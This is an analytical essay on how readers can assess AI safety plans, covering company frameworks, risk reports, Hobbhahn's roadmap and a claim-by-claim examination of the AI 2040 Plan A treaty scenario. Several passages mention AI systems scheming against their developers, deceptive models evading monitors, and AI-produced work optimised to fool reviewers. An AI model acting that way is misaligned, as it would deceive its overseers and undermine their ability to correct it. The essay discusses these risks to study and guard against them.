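# Judging AI safety plans: expert judgment and the credibility of the people who write them

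## What AI safety plans are and why judging them takes experts

An AI safety plan sets out what a company, a government or several governments should do to keep the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) acceptable. Those risks include misuse, such as a small group getting help with a biological weapon, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Companies, research institutes and individual researchers write these plans. Nearly every plan depends on claims that most readers cannot check, such as that a monitoring system will catch a deceptive model or that inspectors can find hidden computer chips. Legislators and others who have to act on a plan therefore end up deciding whom to believe.

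### Four kinds of plan

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. One current example is the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Version 3.4 took effect in July. The policy uses four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone, because it argues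 that if one careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

Frameworks change about as fast as models do. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards at each stage of a model's life: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse after public release.

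A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the danger its own models pose at a given date. Anthropic has now committed to producing one every three to six months. Some risk reports take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes its argument in numbered claims. One claim covers what to expect based on earlier models and training incentives, and another covers what the company found when it tested the models' alignment.

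Technical roadmaps list the research and engineering needed before AI systems reach a given level of ability. Both companies and individual researchers write them. Anthropic, for example, keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports on whether it has met its goals. Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) is built around two minimum goals: developers must protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the first AI system that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate.

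The largest-scale plans are proposals for governments, such as the AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" (July 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations a chip performs) and monitors those above 10²². The coalition would also track AI chips and restrict some research. The aim is to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, possibly for decades.

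### Authors, assessors and readers

Each of these documents involves three roles: an author who writes the plan, an assessor with relevant expertise who judges it, and a reader who has to act on it without that expertise, as an official, investor, journalist or voter.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was a trial run and the company's first risk report. Its title page lists who wrote and reviewed it. Four people wrote the main text, two other Anthropic staff reviewed it internally, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed it externally. The report concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Readers received both reviews along with this conclusion, which gave them much more to judge it by.

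Whether someone is an expert or an ordinary reader depends more on the question than on the person. A specialist in chip security can assess a treaty's chapter on inspections but is an ordinary reader of the chapter on sanctions. Under Anthropic's current policy, in-house specialists draft each risk report, and the chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy, so those two are partly readers of their own staff's work. According to the policy, the company also wants outside assessors who know how tests of AI models can mislead, have reasons to be candid, and hold no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

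### Hobbhahn's call for a plan

Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, wrote his roadmap out of frustration. In January 2025 he thought it plausible that an AI system could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027. That would give the companies two or three years to prepare, and he could find no detailed public plan for that timeline. He thought two existing lists of steps, by Sam Bowman and Holden Karnofsky, were inadequate given the stakes, though he granted that neither man had meant to write a full plan. (Both helped write Anthropic's pilot report later that year.) Hobbhahn considered safety frameworks real progress but wanted far more detail.

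To illustrate the gap, Hobbhahn imagined a company that says it will build human-level AI by 2027 and will carry out whatever safety plan it is given, provided the delay is at most three months. He offered his own plan as a bare minimum, comparable to adding brakes to a car before anyone has thought about seatbelts. He said developers should keep the model's written reasoning legible and faithful to what the model is doing, and monitor it closely. They should also build controls that still work if the model is scheming and its reasoning shows no sign of it.

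He then listed this answer's faults. It did not specify the assumed or acceptable level of risk. It relied on several safeguards without evidence that they fail independently. It was also inconsistent, because a company unwilling to wait more than three months might equally refuse to give anything up for more legible reasoning. An outside assessor would look for these faults, and few people who write safety plans volunteer them.

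Hobbhahn wanted companies to publish their detailed plans, without any secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise them. He also wanted a funder to offer a prize for the best plan "as judged by an expert panel". Companies have since published more, especially risk reports, so the complaint is less true than it was. But the deadline has moved closer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in November, in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, that some people expect AI to be able to train its own more powerful successor as early as summer 2027.

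### The case for expert authors and assessors

The argument for having an expert panel judge AI safety plans, even though the plans affect everyone, has three premises: the steps of a plan draw on several technical fields, much of the knowledge needed to judge them is unwritten or confidential, and there can be no trial run for the worst failures.

Judging the treaty proposal takes knowledge of several fields. To say whether its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough, one has to know how models' abilities grow with the scale of training and how fast better algorithms shift that relation. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they note that several near-frontier models sit only slightly above the limit (they put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴). Judging whether the limit could be enforced takes different knowledge. The coalition would have to locate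 existing chips from supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored sites, and it would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. The proposal also includes legal limits on research, for which Scher and colleagues look to nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents.

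Strength in one field does not make up for a mistake in another. Perfect chip accounting would achieve little if better algorithms made dangerous training possible on a few unmonitored chips, which is why the proposal also restricts research. No one is an expert in every field the plan covers, so it needs a team to write it and a team to assess it, and each member takes much of it on trust.

Unwritten knowledge is harder to exhibit, but it sometimes shows in recollections. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, recalled the early work on training AI systems from human preferences, which researchers first tried on Atari games. The method took many rounds of adjustment, and a colleague's intuitions about tuning were "pretty important" to its success. Someone who had only read about the method would have had poor grounds for predicting whether it would work.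 The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and also the skills to apply them to new questions. Those skills matter for judging plans for advanced AI because the questions these plans raise are largely new.

Companies also withhold some of what they know. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) blacked out passages that would have made misuse easier or revealed commercially sensitive information, and showed the full text to METR and to its own technical staff. The public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap also has gaps, and only employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company see the full version. Anthropic's policy calls a report "significantly redacted" if the cuts prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with its conclusions. The policy requires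 external review of such a report once the company's models cross the automated-research threshold.

Secrecy and unwritten skill support slightly different conclusions. Secrecy calls for experts with access to the withheld material, because even twenty years in a field doesn't let someone read a redacted page. Those experts are a much smaller group, and the developer helps choose them.

Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and improve the next design. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) to appear only once AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people working to make AI more capable have objective measures such as revenue and can try again after failing, while alignment researchers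 have only human judgement, which may be faulty, and possibly one attempt. If they are right, someone has to use their knowledge to judge the plans before they are tried.

This premise covers less of a typical plan than people sometimes suggest. Testers can attack a monitoring system before anyone relies on it, and inspectors can rehearse. Leike's optimism rests partly on improving methods step by step on today's models, although he warns that success in "easy mode" may not carry over to systems smarter than their overseers. Nobody can rehearse that transition, and nobody has experience of it. Scher and colleagues say that no one knows how to align advanced AI to human values. Experts know which methods have failed and which tests mislead, which is valuable but falls well short of being able to certify a plan. The argument therefore makes a good case that expertise is necessary, but not that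 there is enough of it.

### Outsiders who were right

Many outsiders have known better than the recognised authorities. John Wentworth (2020), in *What Money Cannot Buy*, gives the example of Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer. In 1774, with smallpox spreading, Jesty scratched pus from a cow with cowpox into the arms of his wife and two children. They had mild symptoms and never caught smallpox, despite several later waves. Edward Jenner popularised the technique twenty years later. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in May 1774, although he had some of Europe's most respected doctors at his disposal. Wentworth thinks those doctors would have warned the king against Jesty.

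Jesty was an outsider to medicine, but he knew about cowpox. He had had the disease himself, and dairy farmers commonly knew that it protected people against smallpox. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, and in this case the doctors had the reputation while the farmer had the relevant knowledge. The story therefore counts against choosing assessors by their titles, but not against requiring them to know the subject. It is also only one case, which Wentworth picked because its outcome was so striking. A king looking for someone like Jesty in 1774 would have had to pick him out from many faith healers and quacks.

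Outsiders can help judge a plan because one sound objection can be enough to reject it, whoever raises it. But a person must know all the places where fatal errors can occur to conclude that a plan has none. This fits Hobbhahn's two proposals, which are to publish plans for everyone to criticise and to have experts pick the winner.

### Whether judging is easier than making

A more technical objection is that although experts should write plans, non-experts can judge them, just as most people can tell whether a meal is good without being able to cook it.

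Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, defended this idea most fully, though he was addressing a different question. He wanted AI systems to produce alignment research and humans to check it, which makes sense only if checking is easier than producing. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to verify. Football spectators can tell who is winning, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers can judge work in far less time than it takes to do.

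Leike's best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, and 94 per cent of the time on whether to accept the most highly rated papers. The 77 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Reviewers can also share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. Since NeurIPS reviewers are researchers in the field, the experiment supports the claim that experts can judge work much faster than they can produce it. This is useful to anyone convening a panel, but it doesn't help a reader who lacks the expertise.

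In *What Money Cannot Buy*, Wentworth considers fields where non-experts have trouble judging performance and many people claim to be experts, some of them sincerely. A buyer who is not already an expert then cannot reliably buy good work at any price. His examples are software, interface design and computer security. Taking lessons does not solve the problem, because the quacks also teach. Wentworth concedes that it is often easier to tell which of several supposed experts is right than to work everything out from first principles. He recommends reading a little about rival views and paying attention to incentives, since Jesty was risking his own family and hobbyists have nothing to sell. He calls such rules "leaky filters".

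The two men argued the point in 2022, in the comments on Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth objected that selecting research that looks good to a human reviewer also selects for whatever fools the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. He held that evaluation is easy in fields such as mathematics and physics because researchers there have found robust definitions of the things they care about, and that alignment has none yet. Another participant illustrated the worry with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, then a proposal that looks promising has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of working, and picking the most promising-looking ones does not improve those odds.

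One reply was that this argument would condemn human proposals as well as those of AI systems. The reasoning was that people trying to solve a problem do not produce texts at random, and that during a long review by well-informed critics, doing good work soon becomes easier than faking it. That seems right to me for ordinary research, but less convincing for a document whose author badly wants approval.

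Leike defended a weaker claim than his slogan suggests. He thought it unlikely that unaided humans could reject every bad proposal, but argued that humans with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. In the later essay he added two exceptions, work designed to deceive and work that nobody can try out. In his example, a reviewer has code that might contain a trap. If the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. He also pointed out that if he is wrong, a person who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else.

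An exchange in the same thread helps to settle how far both are right. One commenter held that recognising a good cipher is plainly easier than inventing one. Another replied with the case of AES, an encryption standard widely considered secure, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what a good cipher has to withstand. Both claims can be true, because judging is easy once a field has learned how to do it, and most of the effort goes into that learning. Joe Carlsmith (2025) says in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that alignment work ending in an experiment or a formal proof is easier to evaluate than conceptual work. An AI safety plan has parts of both sorts. Its central claim, that the whole plan will hold when systems are far more capable, is conceptual. Leike's principle is least reassuring for that claim, because nobody can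 test it in advance.

### Whose decision it is

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

They have a point, because technical skill cannot settle how much prosperity to give up for how much safety. Scher and colleagues write that their treaty would prevent some useful AI from being built, add some risk of authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead in the technology, and cause losses to industry and financial markets. They hold that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. An engineer can say whether inspectors would find the chips, but has no more say than anyone else in whether the treaty is worth these losses. Company plans raise the same difficulty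 more sharply, since under Anthropic's policy two executives ordinarily decide whether the benefits justify the risks, and the people who bear those risks are mostly not customers or staff. Anthropic writes that third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. According to Hashim and colleagues, proposals in California in November 2026 included independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdowns.

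So this objection defeats the case for rule by experts, but not the case for expert assessors. Voters choosing between two plans need to be told if neither would work. In practice, however, the roles of assessors and voters overlap. The treaty sets its threshold low on the view that an error on the high side would be far worse than one on the low side. The threshold looks like a technical number, but it depends on that judgement about harms, so an assessor who endorses the number also endorses the judgement.

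### The novice facing two experts

Plans need expert assessors, but choosing an assessor seems to take the expertise the reader lacks. This problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

Goldman gave the problem its standard modern form by asking whether a novice can be justified in trusting one person more than another when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. Experts judging each other start from their own views of the subject, but the novice has no opinions in the field, or none confident enough to use, and has no time to become an expert before deciding.

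Part of the trouble is that much of what experts say is, in Goldman's word, esoteric: it belongs to the field, and the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Other statements are exoteric, meaning that they lie outside the field and a novice may be able to check them. Goldman's answer to Hardwig is that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. He lists five places to look for them:

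- **The arguments** the two experts give for their own views and against each other's. A novice who cannot follow the substance may still notice that one expert has an answer to every point while the other leaves points unanswered. Goldman treats this as a real but inconclusive sign, and warns that a quick, smooth manner may be mere coaching.
- **Agreement** from other experts on one side or the other, though he doubts that simply counting them is enough.
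- **Appraisals by other experts** ("meta-experts") of how competent the two are, including degrees and professional accreditation.
- **Interests and biases** that bear on the question in dispute.
- **Track records**, meaning how each expert's past judgements turned out.

These sources overlap. Goldman notes that established authorities grant credentials when they are satisfied that the candidate shares their methods and basic beliefs, so a degree is partly another sign of agreement. The overlap is worse for AI safety plans, because the people best placed to appraise a developer's claims are often its employees or reviewers it selected, which makes their appraisals hard to separate from their interests. Track records are thin where they matter most, because nobody has yet controlled a system much smarter than its overseers. But authors have made smaller claims, such as forecasts with dates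 and assurances about earlier models, and the outcomes of many of these are now known.

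## Breaking a plan into claims and finding the ones it depends on

Goldman's five sources help a novice decide whom to trust on one question. A plan for advanced AI raises dozens of questions, and its authors may understand some of them well and others poorly. A reader therefore has to break the plan into its separate claims before judging its authors' credibility.

### How to make the list

The first task is to list everything that has to be true for the plan to work. Most entries will be feasibility claims, which are statements that someone can carry out a step by a given time and at a given cost. The authors will have stated many of these and taken others for granted. A reader can find the unstated ones by going through the plan step by step and asking who acts, with what equipment, and why they would agree to do it.

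Then suppose that each claim in turn is false and work out what happens. If the plan fails, the claim is critical. If the plan only becomes slower or more expensive, the claim can wait. For each critical claim, note:

- the field it belongs to, which determines who could judge it
- who made it, since this may be a contributor or commentator and not the plan's authors
- its basis, such as a measurement, a model, a historical precedent or a guess
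- the uncertainty its maker stated, along with any conditions
- whether anyone outside the authors' circle has checked it

Conditions are the part of a claim that people most often leave out. "Inspectors can find 98 per cent of the chips" is a much stronger claim than "inspectors can find 98 per cent of the chips if both governments open their records", but the two look the same once someone shortens them for a headline.

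### What Plan A proposes

"AI 2040: Plan A" suits this exercise because its authors attached numbers to much of it. The six authors, who include project lead Thomas Larsen and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, belong to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ends badly. The new plan, published on 9 July 2026, would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its *AI 2040* announcement.

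*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the plan, which is written as a year-by-year story. In 2029, with superintelligence about a year away, an American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Research resumes in 2030 under supervision. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the countries pause again and use that AI to work on alignment. In 2040 regulators allow a careful advance to superintelligence.

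Kokotajlo explained the four principles behind the deal in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (highlights in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments should buy time. Companies should publish nearly everything about how they train models but keep customers' conversations private. AI should spread widely, so that no small group of companies or officials controls it. Progress should also be reversible, so China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, and each would expect to lose them if the deal collapsed. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction.

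Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan but is not a listed author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the countries don't simply stop. He argues that arms-control agreements tend to fall apart, that a hidden project would eventually catch up, and that chips and algorithms keep improving until a small laboratory could train something dangerous. He concludes that the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

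In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi predicted that most people would discuss a handful of points: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the main sources of compute, threaten mutual destruction of compute, and expect a very fast decade anyway. None of these is a claim that anyone can check. Most of the checkable claims are in the supplements and in the authors' later replies to readers. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, helps in finding them. So does Friedman's critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which collects several of the authors' less encouraging estimates.

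| Claim | Figure | Conditions | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators can trace existing AI chips | About 98.5% | Makers' sales and customer records are available | Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten |
| A hidden Chinese project can divert some chips | 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) | The US carries out the plan competently; China starts a year before the deal and also acts competently; the US gets no unambiguous evidence | AI Futures Project, as quoted by a reader |
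| Less compute for research slows AI progress | Ten times less compute makes it six times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8) | Depends heavily on how fast software is improving now | AI Futures Project |
| Monitoring equipment can be ready soon | One to two years | Someone funds and builds it | Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten |
| A hidden project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040 | About 10% | The project has about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal | One of the authors, replying to a reader |
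| The deal collapses or badly decays | About 50%; 48% within ten years | Governments have adopted the deal | The authors; Friedman cites the 48% |
| Governments adopt Plan A | 3% to 15% | None stated; the range covers the authors' separate guesses | The authors, as Hamamoto reports |

### Which of these are critical

The AI Futures Project has itself identified some of the claims its plan does and doesn't depend on. In the scenario, the countries become confident by January 2030 that they can stop thieves from copying model weights, and training resumes. The group says this date isn't "loadbearing", because the countries could stay paused until they were confident. It adds that the countries do need to be able to agree eventually on whether theft is preventable. One author also told a critic that the plan would still work without its ban on new open-weight models (those anyone can download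 and run).

The plan has a similar fallback, at least in part, if the monitoring equipment is late. The first year of the deal relies on declarations, visits and a halt to training, which are crude but quick to set up, and the more refined equipment comes later. If that equipment took five years, the halt would last longer. Cost seems unlikely to be the obstacle, since Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. But Friedman points out that, by the authors' own assessment, much of the core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, is behind schedule or hasn't begun.

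All these fallbacks amount to waiting. If alignment remains unsolved in 2040, the plan also allows the pause to continue. Each fallback makes one claim less critical but makes the plan depend more on another, that the deal will last, and the authors give that about even odds. A reader who decides one claim at a time that it isn't critical, because the countries could always wait, will miss how much the plan now depends on their being able to wait.

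### Following one claim through

Tracing chips is mainly accounting, customs work and intelligence, so a machine-learning researcher has no special authority on it. The 98.5 per cent figure is Alexander's. Hamamoto notes that the scenario's main text instead says that after a year of inspections each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview puts about 99 per cent of AI compute in large data centres whose owners could declare it. These figures are close but measure different things, and chips in large data centres have not necessarily been counted.

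The basis is a reconstruction from sales records. About 1 per cent of sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners retired the chips. Satellite images reveal data centres holding about half of the missing chips. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward. This all happens in the story, so it is a forecast of how well a search would go.

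Two outside estimates show how accurately people can count chips now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's whole supply at 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, against roughly 20 million worldwide. The range for China alone is therefore 3 million wide, or 15 per cent of the world's stock, while Plan A requires an error of about 1 per cent.

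That shows that the tracing figure depends on two rival governments cooperating, and therefore on politics as well as record-keeping. The claim could still be true, because the outside analysts had no inspectors and no access to Chinese customers' accounts, and a smuggled chip that turns up in a declared Chinese data centre counts as found.

A small percentage of the world's compute can also be a large amount. In the scenario, 0.001 per cent is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 280 million. One per cent of that is 2.8 million, as much as ChinaTalk estimates all of China has. The authors' median estimate for the hidden project, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million.

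Whether such a project is dangerous depends on the next figure in the table, the sixfold slowdown. The authors think that if nobody slowed down, AI would go from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. If a hidden project has 30 times less compute, and the authors' rule (ten times less compute, six times slower) extends to that case as a power law, its progress would be about 14 times slower and the same advance would take about 14 years. At the pessimistic end of the authors' interval, where ten times less compute slows progress only 3.5 times, it would take a little over six. By this estimate, which is much cruder than the authors' own model, the hidden project would finish after 2040 in the first case but could finish well before then in the second.

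Public research makes the calculation harder, because a hidden project can read everything the legal ones publish. When a reader of the further-work post raised the danger of hidden projects, a co-author accepted that algorithms spread to them but pointed out that chips do not. This is why the plan lets legal data centres grow while regulators hold algorithms back. (Tom Davidson, another critic, objects that the growing stock of chips would speed up the race if the deal broke down.) The 10 per cent chance of a hidden project succeeding is therefore derived from the other estimates and doesn't independently support them. The authors also write that many of their team had different intuitions about hidden projects.

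### Where the authors say they are weak

The AI Futures Project is unusually direct about which parts of Plan A fall outside its knowledge. The group writes "We aren't economists" and calls its economic model "relatively scrappy". Some of the scenario's most striking numbers come from that model, such as economic growth of about 50 per cent in 2032 and a payment to every American adult that reaches about $1 million a year by 2035. The group also says it knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI, and asks for help from people who understand how the Chinese Communist Party would see such a deal. It is especially unsure how to set up an American regulator and how the American government would change once AI had spread through it.

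The plan could still work if its economic model were badly wrong, because citizens would still be paid, though they would get less. Errors in its political claims would be more serious, because the plan depends on China agreeing and on the deal lasting, and both claims are in the field where the authors ask for help.

Their estimates of adoption have also moved. The interview with Rodriguez and Cox gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it", and Lawfare, introducing a podcast with Kokotajlo, notes that he has already changed his estimate. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 17 per cent chance that the US and China would be party to any treaty controlling or monitoring AI by 2030, and a 42 per cent chance by 2040 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024)). Almost any such treaty would count, including ones much weaker than Plan A. If the 17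 per cent is right, the top of their first range is too high, because it would mean that nearly every treaty by 2030 was as sweeping as theirs. The forecast is more than a year old, though, and politicians have taken much more interest in AI since.

Kokotajlo has changed the order of the steps. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The early steps then depend less on Beijing and more on American domestic politics, another subject on which the authors ask for help.

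### Whether a verified deal would last

Friedman accepts that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI, but he argues that a common fear does not settle who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better monitoring doesn't solve this, because it can reveal violations but gives neither country a reason to keep accepting the rules as leaders, technology and relative power change. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could withdraw.

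A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* found a gap in the same area. The plan details how each country could destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while doing its job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the president calls Xi Jinping. "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic expects governments to hesitate before putting their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms, and asks whether the plan would lead to regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

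One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. The author said that open research and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present, even if governments handled everything else without a detailed plan, and that the team would gladly adopt a better design if someone offered one. The author conceded that the argument that China would want a deal becomes much weaker if China catches up or never sees a gap of a few months as fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, since whichever country is behind gains more from a slowdown.

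In his interview, Kokotajlo compared Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted each other throughout the war, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet their staffs coordinated constantly. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side of Plan A in similar daily contact. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate closely, but it is less helpful for judging how long they will keep doing so, because the alliance ended soon after the defeat of their common enemy.

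These replies make a fair case that Plan A is better than having no deal, and a reader choosing between plans can accept that comparison. They do much less to show that the deal would hold. The authors themselves give even odds that it collapses or seriously decays, which is hard to distinguish from agreeing with Friedman. A reader who needs the slowdown to last until 2040 is relying on the claim most likely to fail.

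### Who reads the evidence

Someone has to interpret the evidence that monitoring equipment produces. If an inspector finds that a building draws more power than its declared chips should need, the cause could be a faulty meter or a secret training run. Friedman therefore rejects the plan's description of its verification system as "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the other's starting declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes.

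The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares detecting dangerous AI research with detecting a nuclear attack. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. Dangerous AI research gives no such signal, so detecting it depends on experts who disagree with one another. The critic argues that nuclear deterrence would be much weaker if it relied on a contentious panel deciding that an attack had probably happened.

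A commenter under the AI Futures Project's launch post described how this might fail even if everyone acts in good faith. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a new training method. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias and about a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time they take up the paper, two American companies and the Europeans have probably copied the method. A month later, there are hints in test results that the new models may be more inclined to scheme, but the president is also dealing with a war in the Middle East. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and would prefer governments to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips.

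Romeo Dean, who led the research on verification, also conceded on a podcast that the slowdown in algorithms "does in fact need to come from the regulatory side", since openness alone would not discourage enough research. The post on further work lists the effect of such regulation as an open question, and says that if the regulation fails, governments may have to limit total compute instead. Another of the plan's authors said that dismantling the chip industry was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. The plan's main protection against bad judgement is that the arguments happen in public, where rival companies, other governments and outside researchers can object. This makes warnings harder to hide, but the people with the power to act can still ignore them.

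So a reader should add an assumption that the authors never stated as a claim: officials will interpret ambiguous evidence correctly, under pressure, for ten years. This is a question for public administration and intelligence analysis, and nobody has estimated its probability.

### Aims that look like forecasts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid part-time to criticise drafts of the plan, published his remaining objections when it came out. He objects mainly to the form of the scenario, which he calls an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. He says readers cannot tell which events the authors want, which they only expect, and which they dislike but included for realism.

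Ngo's main example is the ending, in which humanity hands control to AI systems in 2040. The authors might think this is the best possible outcome, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to aim for. Ngo wants a far slower handover. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal begins, because most people will hear only that the plan recommends giving power to AI by 2040. He also worries that if safety advocates publish a "slowdown" with centuries of scientific progress in five years, anyone who wants a slower pace will look unreasonable in political debate.

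According to Hamamoto, the authors say that carrying out Plan A is their recommendation and that the effects that follow are their predictions. Alexander separates recommendation from prediction differently, saying that America makes only good choices because the story requires it, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. Neither rule settles every case. For example, the Consortium, which governs AI in the scenario, repeatedly makes wise decisions, but it has both American members, who are wise by stipulation, and Chinese members, who are supposed to be realistic.

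Someone listing a plan's claims can avoid this problem by labelling each one as an aim, a forecast or an assumption. An aim needs an argument that it is worth having, and a forecast needs evidence. An assumption needs neither within the scenario, but nothing that follows from it is evidence that the plan would work. The scenario assumes that the American government is competent, and the table's estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent is conditional on that competence, so anyone who quotes the estimate without the condition is treating an assumption as a finding.

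### Multiplying the claims

If a plan needs five independent claims to be true, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With ten such claims, the chance is about 35 per cent, so the plan is more likely to fail than to succeed even though each claim is likely to be true.

The assumption that none of the claims affects another matters a great deal. If we know only that each of the five claims has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 per cent, if they always fail together. Suppose all five depend on a competent government, and there is an 80 per cent chance of getting one. Each claim has a 99 per cent chance of holding with a competent government and a 54 per cent chance without one. Each still has a 90 per cent chance overall,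 but the chance that all five hold is now 77 per cent. Plan A's claims are linked in this way, because the same officials would trace the chips, run the inspections and maintain the deal.

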